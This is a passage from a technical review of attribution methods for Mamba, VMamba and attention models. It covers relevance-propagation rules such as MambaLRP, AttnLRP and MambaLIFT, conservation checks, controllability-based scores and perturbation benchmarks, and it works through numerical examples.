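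The link extends to the whole network. In the detached model, each block, together with its skip connection, is a linear map I + T, where T holds a matrix for every pair of positions. Ignoring biases and the frozen normalisation factors, the map from embeddings to final vectors is the product of these maps over all the layers. Rollout has the same form but replaces each matrix in T with one number. The full matrices are too large to build, because a model with 1,024 channels would need about a million numbers for every pair of positions in every layer. LRP avoids building them by starting from a single output and multiplying one row vector backward through the layers.

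In matrix terms, MambaLRP's half-and-half rule makes a block's T the average of two exact linear forms of that block. One freezes the gate, as H does, and the other freezes the S6 output, which gives the diagonal matrix that attributes each position's output to that position.

| | Rollout of H | LaTIM with ALTI-Logit | MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ, B and C | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| SiLU on the main branch | Frozen sigmoid | SiLU applied to each piece | Frozen sigmoid |
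| Gate | Frozen | Frozen | Half the relevance to each branch |
| Input and output projections | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Skip connection | Identity with a fixed weight of 1 | Left out of the Mamba formulas | Share set by the actual values |
| Combining layers | Product of channel averages | Signed effect of each layer, then unsigned rollout | Signed and channel by channel |

If MambaLRP beats rollout, the reason can't be a better treatment of selection, because both methods treat Δ, B and C as constants.

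Some methods don't freeze these coefficients. *MambaLIFT* (2026), for example, explains the vision model VMamba by measuring changes from a reference input. It uses symmetric rules to divide those changes among the factors of a product, including the three-factor term Δ·B·x that writes a token into the state.

### Rules for attention layers

Transformers pose the same problem in a different place. An attention head computes y_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j, where the weights a_ij depend on the tokens. For the simplified case in which the scores fed to softmax and the input vectors both average to zero under the attention weights, Ali, Schnake and colleagues prove that Gradient × Input leaves a residual of

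2 Σ_i Cov_i(q, x) · ∂f/∂y_i

Here q stands for the scores fed to softmax, and Cov_i is their covariance with the input vectors under the attention weights for position i. The residual is zero only if the scores and the vectors are uncorrelated under these weights, which is unlikely because the head computes the scores from the vectors.

Their fix is to freeze the weights, which sends all the relevance to the values and none to the queries or keys. They note that earlier work used the same strategy for long short-term memory networks, which also have multiplicative gates. MambaLRP applies the corresponding rule to S6, with α_ij in place of a_ij.

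Achtibat et al. (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give the attention weights some credit. Their rule sends half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights. The half that reaches the weights then passes through softmax to the scores, and from there the rule divides it equally between queries and keys. They tested it on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and report that it was more faithful than existing methods. With z_k for the scores fed to softmax and a_k for the resulting weights, the softmax step is

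R(z_k) = z_k · (R(a_k) − a_k Σ_m R(a_m))

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same formula by applying Gradient × Input to softmax. The rule therefore has the weaknesses of Gradient × Input and can lose relevance. For scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119. If the larger weight receives a relevance of 1, only 0.238 reaches the scores. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the weights unchanged but change the relevances to 1.43 and −1.19.

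Equal splitting can also give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function, because the relevance each factor receives depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the three factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. In a test with two small linear-attention image classifiers that differed only in the order of multiplication, their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical explanations up to scale.

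You et al. also compared both attention rules with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when each token is masked in turn. On SST film reviews, freezing the weights gave a correlation of 0.52 with these scores, and AttnLRP gave 0.22. On the longer IMDB reviews the difference was negligible, at 0.26 and 0.25. The advantage of freezing was largest in the middle and later layers.

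This is surprising, because freezing the attention weights removes a real influence of the tokens, which one would expect to make the relevance scores worse. You and colleagues suggest that the softmax rule adds more error than ignoring this influence does, since the rule rests on a linear approximation around the current attention scores. They tested only BERT, a fairly small transformer, and masking a token may give the model an unnatural input. Their result may not carry over to S6, where freezing may discard more because it also hides erasure.

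### What a hybrid model needs

Models such as Nemotron 3 and Granite 4.0 contain both Mamba-2 and attention layers, so an explanation has to pass through both. In the Mamba-2 layers, one would detach the decay factors, B, C and the normaliser, and apply MambaLRP's rules to the SiLUs and gates. In the attention layers, one would detach the attention weights. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues point out that their gate rule applies to other architectures with multiplicative gates, which would include the gated MLPs in many language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, one would also detach the weights that combine the outputs of the chosen sub-networks. A single backward pass then gives the scores.

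AttnLRP would fit into the same pass because, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes, its rules can be run as Gradient × Input after modifying the product, normalisation and activation layers.

Selection is harder to treat consistently. Combining AttnLRP in the attention layers with MambaLRP in the recurrent ones would give a token credit for helping the model choose what to read if the choice happens in an attention layer, but not if it happens in a Mamba-2 layer. The scores would then depend on which kind of layer made the selection, which would bias any comparison between the two kinds. Freezing the attention weights as well would remove the inconsistency, but then neither kind of selection would get any credit.

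Splitting credit in both kinds of layer would also be consistent, but the result of equal splitting again depends on how the products are grouped. Mamba-2 can compute the same output from a running state or from a table of pairwise weights. With one state number, no decay, C = 4, B = 3 and x = 2, the output is 24. The running state multiplies B by x first, so equal splitting gives x a relevance of 6. The table multiplies C by B first, so x gets 12. The explanation would change with the algorithm, even though the model and its output stayed the same. Freezing B and C gives x the full 24 either way.

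Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba-2 in parallel and combines their outputs, which complicates relevance propagation. The proportional rule divides relevance between the two according to their contributions in each channel, so when these contributions nearly cancel, both receive large scores of opposite sign. Token scores that pass through such a channel may be large even though the block hardly changed the model's output.

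In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) introduce DynamicLRP, which attaches a relevance rule to each basic tensor operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, rather than to whole layers as earlier software did. This more general approach could spare developers from writing new code for each hybrid. With rules for 47 types of operation, DynamicLRP covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Mamba.

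Automatic differentiation doesn't store everything LRP needs. The gradient of a sum is 1 for each input, so the software discards the inputs, but LRP needs their values to divide the relevance among them. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can reconstruct the missing ones, and then completes the division.

A rule for every operation doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Lee and Millan Arias illustrate their method with a rule that divides a sum's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their absolute values. Applied to the state update, which adds the new token to the old state, this rule would give positive credit to a token that lowered the output. Rules for each multiplication also don't settle whether to treat Δ, B and C as constants. Lee and Millan Arias test faithfulness on two image classifiers and the language models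 RoBERTa and Flan-T5, none of which has a recurrent layer.

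## Credit for the selection parameters, and checks that relevance adds up

Freezing Δ, B and C makes the relevance scores add up, but they then leave out each token's effect on what the layer writes, keeps and reads out. The scores therefore miss almost all the influence of a token that mostly erases the state, such as token 2 in the three-token example.

A method can conserve relevance without this loss by letting all the factors of a product vary and dividing their joint effect among them. Jintu Kakati and Niladri Puhan do this for the image classifier VMamba in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

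### Explaining a difference from a reference

Each VMamba block reads an image's patches in four orders along the rows and columns, runs S6 on each sequence and merges the outputs.

MambaLIFT explains f(x) − f(x⁰), the change in the class score from a reference image x⁰ to the input x, rather than the score f(x) itself. The reference might be a plain image in the dataset's average colour. In their main experiments, Kakati and Puhan use four images of random noise as references and average the four resulting explanations.

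The approach follows DeepLIFT, an older method for ordinary feed-forward networks. The model runs on both images, and each number z inside it changes by δz = z − z⁰. The relevance of z is m_z · δz, where the *multiplier* m_z replaces the gradient in Gradient × Input. Each operation's rule must conserve relevance, meaning the sum of m_x · δx over the inputs must equal the sum of m_y · δy over the outputs.

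For a linear step y = wx + b, the input's multiplier is w times the output's, and the bias b drops out because it is the same in both runs. For a function of one number, the rule multiplies by δy/δx, the slope of the straight line between the reference point and the actual point. For SiLU with a reference of zero, this slope is SiLU(x)/x = σ(x), the sigmoid that MambaLRP freezes.

### Dividing credit for a product

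When both factors of y = ab change, the change in y has three parts:

δy = b⁰ δa + a⁰ δb + δa δb

The first part would occur if only a changed and the second if only b did. The last needs both, and MambaLIFT halves it, as DeltaTrace does:

R_a = b⁰ δa + ½ δa δb

R_b = a⁰ δb + ½ δa δb

Suppose a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 5, so their product rises from 2 to 15. The separate effects are 4 and 3, and the joint effect is 6. Splitting the joint effect equally gives shares of 7 and 6. If both references are zero, only the joint effect remains and each factor gets half, as in MambaLRP's gate rule. MambaLRP therefore treats SiLU and the gate as MambaLIFT would with zero references. The main difference between the methods is that MambaLRP freezes the selection parameters and the normalisation divisor, while MambaLIFT doesn't.

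The term that writes a token into the state, Δ · B · x, has three factors. Its change contains three separate effects, three pairwise ones and one that needs all three factors to change. MambaLIFT halves each pairwise effect and splits the last one into thirds. For factors a, b and c,

R_a = b⁰c⁰ δa + ½ c⁰ δa δb + ½ b⁰ δa δc + ⅓ δa δb δc

and the other two shares follow by swapping the letters. With zero references, the product 2 × 3 × 4 splits into 8, 8 and 8. Equal splitting two factors at a time would make the shares depend on which multiplication comes first, as You and colleagues showed. Kakati and Puhan prove that their rule is the average over the three possible groupings. It is also the *Shapley value*, which averages each factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could change.

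The credit each factor gets still depends partly on how the factors are grouped. C multiplies the finished state in a separate step that uses the two-factor rule. With a single token and zero references, C gets half of the product C · Δ · B · x, while Δ, B and x get a sixth each. The three-factor rule treats Δ, B and x symmetrically, but the order of operations in the layer still determines how credit is divided between the write term and C.

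### Carrying relevance back through the state

The state update multiplies the old state by the decay, Ā_t h_{t−1}, and both of these can differ from their reference values. Under the two-factor rule, the old state's multiplier is

Ā_t⁰ + ½ δĀ_t

times the multiplier of the new state. This is the midpoint between the reference decay and the actual decay, and over several steps the midpoints multiply. The decay's own share goes to the step size Δ_t. The step size also earns a share from the write term, and MambaLIFT adds the two before passing them back to the token's vector.

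The three-token example shows how this affects an erased token when the reference is three blank tokens, each with a value of 0 and a step size of 0.1. The reference state and output are then always zero, so the scores must sum to the full y₃ of 0.241. Two one-sided rules also conserve relevance. One carries it back with the actual decay and the other with the reference decay, and each assigns the rest of the change to the step size.

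| Decay used to carry relevance back | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.122 | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.241 |
| Midpoint (MambaLIFT) | 0.471 | −0.330 | 0.100 | 0.241 |
| Reference | 0.819 | −0.678 | 0.100 | 0.241 |

With the actual decay, the scores are the same as with frozen coefficients, and token 1's score is reduced by the whole loss from its erasure. With the reference decay, token 1's score is what it would have contributed if token 2 had been blank, and token 2's score is reduced by the whole loss. The midpoint rule splits the loss equally between the two scores.

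A user could also replace the tokens with blanks one at a time and measure the drop in y₃. The drops are 0.122 for token 1, −0.678 for token 2 and 0.100 for token 3, which sum to −0.456. No scores that sum to 0.241 can match all three drops, because tokens 1 and 2 interact. The midpoint scores don't match the drop for either of those two tokens, but unlike the frozen scores, they show that token 2 lowered the output.

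### Selection, content, skip and memory

MambaLIFT keeps the shares of relevance separate as they pass through a block, so they can be broken down by mechanism. *Selection* is the relevance that reaches a token through Δ, B and C. *Content* is the relevance of the value x that the layer writes to the state. *Skip* is the relevance that takes S6's direct link from its input to its output at the same position, which is separate from the skip connection around the whole block. In the example, content gets 0.368 and selection gets −0.128. The selection share is the sum of +0.212 for token 1, which was written to the state more strongly than a blank would have been, and −0.340 for token 2.

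*Memory* is the part of the selection and content relevance that the layer reads out at least one step after it enters the state. In the example, memory includes all of that relevance except token 3's 0.100, and it makes up 58% of the total.

Kakati and Puhan computed these shares for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on VMamba-T, the smaller of the two versions they studied. Content relevance was positive in all 14 blocks, while selection relevance was negative in nine. In those nine blocks, the selection parameters computed from the photographs, which control what the model writes, keeps and reads, lowered the score of the predicted class relative to parameters computed from noise. Memory's share of the relevance in the scan rose from 0.21 in the first block to between 0.59 and 0.76 in the third of the network's four stages.

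These shares cover only part of each explanation, because the skip connections around the blocks carried 38% to 84% of the relevance at each block's input. The shares also depend on the reference. On the first 250 images, memory accounted for 30% of the class-score difference with noise references, 10% with the average colour and 56% with a blurred copy of the image. When Kakati and Puhan intervened on single mechanisms, the effects often did not match the shares.

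Kakati and Puhan used two versions of VMamba, both with one state number per channel and no output gate. They leave gated versions and larger states to future work, so their results don't yet cover the standard Mamba block or language models. MambaLIFT is also much slower than MambaLRP. It took 2.2 seconds to explain one VMamba-T prediction with a single reference, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP, mainly because MambaLIFT ran in 64-bit arithmetic. Each additional reference needs its own backward pass.

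### Influence on the state

Another approach comes from control theory, where a system is *controllable* if its inputs can steer its state to any chosen value. *X-VMamba* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) uses this idea to score image patches by how strongly they can move the state of an S6 layer.

Their first attempt measured a patch's effect on the final state. Every later patch shrinks that effect, so the heat-maps lit up at the corners of the image, where the scanning paths start and end. Mabrok and Zafari blame the measure for this pattern, because the classifiers they study average the outputs at all positions and don't read the final state. Their *Jacobian* score therefore adds up a patch's effect on every output. In the notation used for S6, the score of position k is

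s_k = Σ_{j ≥ k} ‖C_j (Ā_{k+1} ⋯ Ā_j) B̄_k‖

where the double bars stand for the size of a matrix. In one channel, the expression inside the bars is α_jk, so the score is the sum of the absolute values in column k of the implicit attention matrix. Mabrok and Zafari write that state-space models have no attention matrices to inspect, but their score is a summary of one.

Their printed algorithm differs slightly from the formula because it sums the effects on all later outputs before taking the absolute value. A patch that raises one later output by 0.5 and lowers another by 0.5 therefore gets 0 from the algorithm but 1 from the formula. For a classifier that averages its outputs, the algorithm's version is closer to what they set out to measure.

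Their second score uses the *controllability Gramian*, a matrix from control theory that records how far inputs can push each part of the state. For the diagonal A of Mamba it reduces to a short formula. With one state number in one channel,

s_k = C_k² B̄_k² / (1 − Ā_k²)

The fraction 1/(1 − Ā_k²) is the sum 1 + Ā_k² + Ā_k⁴ + …, which describes a state that decays by the same factor Ā_k at every later step. In S6, the decay factors of later tokens determine how long token k's information lasts, and Ā_k applies only to what earlier tokens left in the state. The Gramian score therefore treats a token that overwrites the state as if its own content faded quickly.

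| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian score | 1.258 | 3.810 | 0.100 |
| Gramian score | 1.157 | 4.075 | 0.055 |
| Contribution to y₁ + y₂ + y₃ (frozen coefficients) | 1.258 | 0.038 | 0.100 |

In the three-token example, token 2 contributes the least to the outputs but ranks first on both scores, because neither score multiplies by the token's value. Its high scores come from its strong write, not from its erasing effect. Both formulas treat the coefficients as constants, so they leave out selection, as MambaLRP does.

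Mabrok and Zafari claim that their scores are faithful by construction. They tested the Jacobian score on MedMamba, a classifier of medical images, with mammograms, photographs of skin lesions and microscope images of blood cells. The maps were diffuse in the first layer and concentrated in deeper ones, for example around the edge of a lesion, and they changed considerably with the scanning order. Mabrok and Zafari support their claim of faithfulness by noting that these areas resemble the ones doctors look at, but this is evidence that the maps are plausible rather than faithful. The maps also don't explain a prediction, because each one covers a single layer and ignores the activations, gates and normalisation between layers. Mabrok and Zafari acknowledge this limitation and suggest relevance propagation as one way around it. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*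 (2025) applies the influence score to Mamba language models.

Influence scores have no total that they ought to reach. Relevance scores do, which makes it possible to check them numerically.

### Checking the totals

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted each example's output score against the sum of its relevance scores, for the 130-million-parameter Mamba on film reviews and for the vision model Vim-S on ImageNet. Under perfect conservation, every point would lie on the diagonal. The Gradient × Input points lay far from it, and the MambaLRP points lay much closer. They attribute the remaining gap to the biases in the linear and convolution layers. They don't report an average error.

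Kakati and Puhan adapted MambaLRP to VMamba and did measure the error. For each of 1,000 images, they divided the gap between the relevance sum and its target by the size of the target, then took the median:

| Method | What the scores should sum to | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | Class score | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| MambaLRP | Class score | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| MambaLIFT | Class score minus the average reference score | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

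On VMamba-T, the sum of MambaLRP's relevance scores differed from the class score by at least 31% for half of the images. The mean squared difference was about 34 times the variance of the class score across images.

This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because the two vision models differ. Vim-S normalises with RMSNorm, which adds no constant, and has no MLP layers. VMamba uses LayerNorm, which adds a learned shift, and has MLP layers with biases. In MambaLRP, these shifts and biases absorb some of the relevance, so it doesn't reach the pixels.

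The size of the error is also less informative about the scores than the table suggests. For a single layer y = 3x + 2 at x = 1, MambaLRP gives x a relevance of 3, which misses the output of 5 by 40%. MambaLIFT with a reference of x⁰ = 0 also gives x a relevance of 3, but its error is zero because its target is the change in output, which is exactly 3. Kakati and Puhan warn against comparing the rows as if they measured the same thing.

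Their explanation of MambaLRP's gap is still partly an assumption. The algebra guarantees that constants absorb relevance, but the published comparison gives only the total gap, not how much each kind of constant absorbed. A mistake in adapting MambaLRP to VMamba would also produce a gap. Adding up the relevance that the constants absorbed and comparing it with the gap would show whether they explain it.

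MambaLIFT's own error is about as small as the model's 32-bit arithmetic allows. Kakati and Puhan recomputed the models in 64-bit arithmetic and compared relevance totals at 138 points inside VMamba-T and 194 inside VMamba-B. The worst relative error was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. They also prove that the rules conserve relevance, so the comparison is mainly evidence that the code follows the rules.

### What a correct total leaves open

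The three carry rules in the example give token 2 a score of 0.018, −0.330 or −0.678, and all three pass a conservation check. Kakati and Puhan made the same comparison on VMamba-T by ranking the pixels of each map by relevance and correlating the rankings with those from the midpoint rule. The correlation was 0.94 with the actual decay and 0.54 with the reference decay. The 0.94 doesn't measure the effect of freezing the coefficients, because the actual-decay variant still gives credit to B and C, and to the step size in the write term.

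The write term was less sensitive to the grouping of its factors. Splitting Δ · B · x two factors at a time gave correlations above 0.99 with the three-factor rule, whichever pair came first. Letting the factors change one after another, so that the last to change gets the whole joint effect, lowered the correlation to 0.83 or 0.85. When Kakati and Puhan left out the joint effects, the scores summed to −0.7% of the class-score difference and the correlation fell to 0.15. Joint effects are therefore large in this model. A conservation check would rule out this last variant but wouldn't help choose among the others.

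Changing the reference had the largest effect on the maps, although the explanations sum correctly for each reference. The model's score for the predicted class was on average 8.94 higher for the photograph than for the average-colour reference, and 8.93 higher than for a black one. The total to explain was therefore almost the same, but the two sets of maps had a correlation of only 0.11. The correlation was 0.22 with a white reference and 0.39 with the average over four noise images.

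Part of the reason is that a pixel's relevance is its multiplier times its change from the reference, so a pixel that matches the reference scores exactly zero. With a black reference, the black parts of a penguin would get no credit, however much the model relied on them. Rankings of individual pixels are also noisy, so the maps probably agree more about broad regions than these correlations suggest.

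Kakati and Puhan chose the noise references and the strength γ of the convolution rule together, because this combination scored best on a pixel-replacement test using images that were not in the final evaluation. A user without such a test must choose a reference by judgement, because the total relevance will be correct for any choice.

A conservation check can also miss errors in the code. Kakati and Puhan planted four faults in their implementation, such as swapping the scan directions, to see whether their checks would detect them. One fault, a wrong slope for SiLU when its input is the same in both runs, left the totals correct. Suppose two pixels feed a SiLU with weights of +1 and −1, and both rise by 2, so the SiLU's input stays at 0. The slope of SiLU at 0 is 0.5, so the pixels should receive +1 and −1. With a wrong slope of 1, they would receive +2 and −2, which also sum to zero.

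Kakati and Puhan found this fault with a *gradient-limit test*. They moved the reference very close to the image, where the multipliers should converge to the model's ordinary gradient, but these multipliers did not. The test works only when γ is 0. The maps in the main experiments use γ = 0.15, which conserves relevance but breaks the link to the gradient, so the test can't check the convolution rule used for those maps.

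## Perturbation tests

Two explanations with the same correct total can rank the inputs differently, so researchers also compare the ranking with the model's behaviour. A *perturbation test* removes inputs in ranked order and records how the output changes. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly when the top-ranked inputs are removed and stay close to its original value when the bottom-ranked ones are.

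### Removing inputs in two orders

Suppose a classifier gives the review "dull plot throughout" a score of 6 for the negative class. "Dull" contributes 5, "plot" contributes 1 and "throughout" contributes nothing, and removing a word removes exactly its contribution. An explanation that ranks the words correctly produces these class scores:

| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
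| Most relevant first | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Least relevant first | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Plot each row as a curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 (nothing removed) to 1 (everything removed). The area under a curve is then the average score along the way, which is 1.33 for the upper row and 4.67 for the lower one. The test result is the difference:

ΔA^F = A(least relevant first) − A(most relevant first) = 3.33

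The F stands for *flipping*, which means replacing an input with a neutral value. An explanation that put "plot" above "dull" would get 0.67, and one that reversed the whole order would get −3.33. Random rankings score zero on average, because reversing an order negates its score.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this measure to test MambaLRP, following a proposal by Blücher and colleagues. The measure uses two orders because a half-blank input is unlike the training data, which alone may lower the score. If the score falls equally in both orders, the subtraction cancels this effect, but it can't cancel an effect that depends on which inputs are missing.

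They replaced inputs with zeros in steps of 10% and tracked the logit of the class the model had originally predicted. For images, zero is the average colour of the ImageNet photographs, because the preprocessing subtracts that average. Ali and colleagues had instead tracked classification accuracy, which changes only when a prediction flips. One can also start from a blank input and restore the original values group by group, but this gives the same result, because restoring the most relevant first produces the same partly blank inputs as removing the least relevant first, in reverse order.

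### The 2024 benchmark

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four text classification tasks. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and Medical BIOS contains short biographies of people in five medical occupations. SNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and Emotion contains tweets labelled with one of six emotions. The classifiers were 89% to 94% accurate. For images they used Vim-S on ImageNet.

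The table gives ΔA^F for the 2.8-billion-parameter model on each text task and for Vim-S. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. "Plain LRP" is the proportional rule with a frozen normalisation divisor but no special treatment of SiLU, S6 or the gate.

| Method | SST-2 | Medical BIOS | SNLI | Emotion | ImageNet (Vim-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.007 | −0.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
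| Gradient × Input | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −1.533 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | −1.908 | −0.747 | −4.228 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 0.530 | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 | 2.676 |
| Plain LRP | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 | 4.715 |

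The numbers are in logits, so they can't be compared across columns. A model that produces larger logits will tend to produce larger areas too.

MambaLRP came first for every model on every task. On Vim-S it scored 76% more than the runner-up, Mamba-Attribution, but its lead was much narrower in some of the text tests. On Emotion with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it scored 5.397 and plain LRP scored 5.199. The benchmark has no confidence intervals, and on SST-2 with the same model the random order scored −0.106, although it should average zero. The overall ranking would probably hold if the tests were repeated, but MambaLRP's lead on Emotion might not.

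Much of the improvement over Gradient × Input came from freezing the normalisation divisor, a rule that Ali, Schnake and colleagues had already proposed for transformers. This rule is the main difference between Gradient × Input and plain LRP. On Vim-S it raised the score from −0.018 to 2.548, a little over half of MambaLRP's total improvement.

Oddly, SmoothGrad scored above zero on all four text tasks with the 130-million-parameter model but below zero on all of them with both larger models. A strongly negative score means that the ranking is informative but in the wrong order. Reversing SmoothGrad's ranking on Emotion would change its score from −4.228 to 4.228, which is better than Mamba-Attribution's. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't investigate this.

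The comparison with the attention-based methods is cleaner for images than for text. The MambaLRP paper uses Ali and colleagues' original code for Vim-S, but no such code existed for language models, so it uses its own versions of rollout and Mamba-Attribution there, with scores taken from the last token's row. A weakness in those versions would widen MambaLRP's lead. The benchmark also leaves out the whole-layer matrix H, so its rollout scores apply only to the version based on S6.

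MambaLRP could also benefit from producing negative scores, which rollout and Mamba-Attribution never do. If negative scores rank last, the least-relevant-first order starts by removing the words that oppose the prediction, and the logit rises. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't specify how they ranked negative scores, so it's hard to say how much of the margin this explains.

### What each rule contributes

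Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed or changed MambaLRP's rules one at a time, using the 130-million model on SST-2 and Vim-S on ImageNet:

| Version of MambaLRP | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| No gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate frozen instead of halved | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| No S6 rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The SiLU rule hardly matters. Without the S6 rule, which freezes Δ, B and C, the ImageNet score falls from 4.715 to 0.144. Yet plain LRP, which lacks the S6, SiLU and gate rules, scored 2.548 on the same model, so leaving out one rule lowered the score far more than leaving out all three. The rules evidently interact, so the fall can't be the S6 rule's own contribution. The result does show that plain gradients through the selection parameters can ruin a ranking, but it doesn't test other ways of giving those parameters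 credit.

The gate results count against the idea that conserving relevance leads to better explanations. Freezing the gate conserves relevance, but it scored lower on both datasets than leaving the gate alone, which doubles the relevance at every block. Leaving the gate alone sends relevance through the block in the same proportions as the half-and-half rule. The two differ only by a factor of 2, which changes the block's weight relative to the skip connection around it. Freezing the gate changes the proportions, because it cuts off the gate branch. These results suggest that losing a branch harms the explanations more than getting the total relevance wrong.

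The rule for the convolutions made almost no difference on Vim-S. The score was 4.684 with the plain proportional rule everywhere and 4.715 with the LRP-γ rule in the convolutions. Also using the γ rule in the input and output projections lowered it to 4.196. The score in the main benchmark is also 4.715, which suggests that this search used the same images, but a gain of 0.03 is too small to have affected the ranking.

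### VMamba and the choice of reference

In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan ran a similar test on two versions of VMamba. They used 1,000 ImageNet images for tuning and another 1,000 for the final comparison, and replaced pixels with the average colour, 10% at a time. They didn't include rollout or Mamba-Attribution, and they had to adapt MambaLRP to VMamba themselves.

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
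|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.117 | −0.060 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.359 | 1.068 |
| Integrated Gradients, average-colour reference | 0.420 | 0.488 |
| Integrated Gradients, four noise references | 2.539 | 2.684 |
| Plain LRP | 0.944 | 0.878 |
| MambaLRP | 3.876 | 3.716 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.160 | 3.810 |

Perturbing VMamba-T's input pixels in random order gave an average class logit of 5.47 over the perturbation sequence. With MambaLIFT's ranking, the average was 3.37 when the most relevant pixels were perturbed first and 7.53 when the least relevant were. Both leading methods scored above zero on more than 99% of the images.

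MambaLIFT has a small but statistically significant advantage over MambaLRP when pixels are replaced with the average colour. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.22 to 0.35 on VMamba-T and 0.03 to 0.16 on VMamba-B. Most of this advantage disappeared when Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with a blurred copy of the image instead. The interval on VMamba-T was then 0.003 to 0.118, which met only their criterion for being no worse than MambaLRP. On VMamba-B the two methods were equivalent within their margin of 0.10. The blur test is more independent, because they had chosen the settings of both methods using the average-colour test on the tuning images.

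The reference made far more difference to Integrated Gradients. Its score on VMamba-T rose from 0.42 to 2.54 when the reference changed from the average colour to four noise images. Part of the increase may come from averaging, since four references require four times as many gradient evaluations. The result still casts some doubt on the low scores for Integrated Gradients in the 2024 benchmark, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list its number of points but not its reference.

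The scores on the tuning images help separate the effect of the reference from the effect of crediting the selection parameters. With γ = 0, the convolutions use the plain proportional rule.

| Method | γ = 0 | γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 1.891 | 3.848 |
| MambaLIFT, average-colour reference | 2.045 | 3.815 |
| MambaLIFT, blurred reference | 2.764 | 3.706 |
| MambaLIFT, four noise references | 2.789 | 4.068 |

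The γ rule, which was designed for ordinary convolutional networks, doubled MambaLRP's score on VMamba but barely changed it on Vim-S. A likely reason is that VMamba has two-dimensional convolutions at the input, between its stages and inside its blocks, and Kakati and Puhan applied the rule to all of them. Without the rule, MambaLRP would have scored lower than Integrated Gradients with noise references, which scored 2.521 on the same images.

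With the average-colour or blurred reference, MambaLIFT scored slightly below MambaLRP at every non-zero γ that Kakati and Puhan tried. It scored higher only with the noise references. MambaLIFT credited the selection parameters Δ, B and C in all these runs, so crediting them doesn't by itself explain its lead with noise. The test offers little evidence on whether crediting these parameters makes the ranking better or worse.

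### The replacement value

Covering pixels with an average-colour patch is only one way to remove them, and text has no natural blank. Recent tests of other models remove inputs differently. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, blurs image regions, runs the image encoder again at each step, and replaces question tokens with the padding token. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces token embeddings with zero vectors. It runs one test that removes the top-ranked tokens and another that keeps only those tokens, and measures the probability of the correct next word in each. The same explanation would score differently depending on these choices.

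Madsen and colleagues call a set of interventions valid for a model only if the model was trained on such inputs, so masking is a fair test only for a model trained on text with masks in it. The Mamba and VMamba models in these benchmarks had ordinary training, so none of the results are valid by this standard. That seems too strict for comparing methods, since all of them are tested on the same unnatural inputs and the random order scores close to zero. But it is a good reason not to treat ΔA^F as a measure of how much the model relied on an input in the original text. The VMamba result also changes when the replacement is blur instead of average colour, so even the comparison between methods can depend on the replacement.

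Text classifiers built on Mamba have a more specific problem because they predict from the last position. If the test replaces a token's embedding with zeros, and the projections have no biases, the gate at that position is zero in every block, so the position's vector stays at zero through all the layers. Removing the last token would therefore erase the output, whatever the other tokens contain. Any method that ranks the last token near the top would score well, and MambaLRP's half-and-half gate rule does shift relevance towards the most recent position. This can't fully explain that rule's success, because the rule also helped on Vim-S, where the test removes only pixels.

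### Removing a token from a recurrent model

Replacing a token in S6 changes its step size as well as its value, so the state differs at every later token. In the three-token example, replacing token 2 with a blank whose step size is 0.1 raises y₃ from 0.241 to 0.919. A blank with a step size of 3 would erase more of the earlier state than token 2 did, and y₃ would fall to 0.145. The test could therefore show token 2 either lowering or raising the output, depending on the replacement.

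A real Mamba layer has no neutral replacement for a token either. A zero vector leaves the learned offset in the step size, so the state still decays at a default rate. The convolution also carries values from the preceding tokens into the blank position, and the recurrence writes them to the state a second time.

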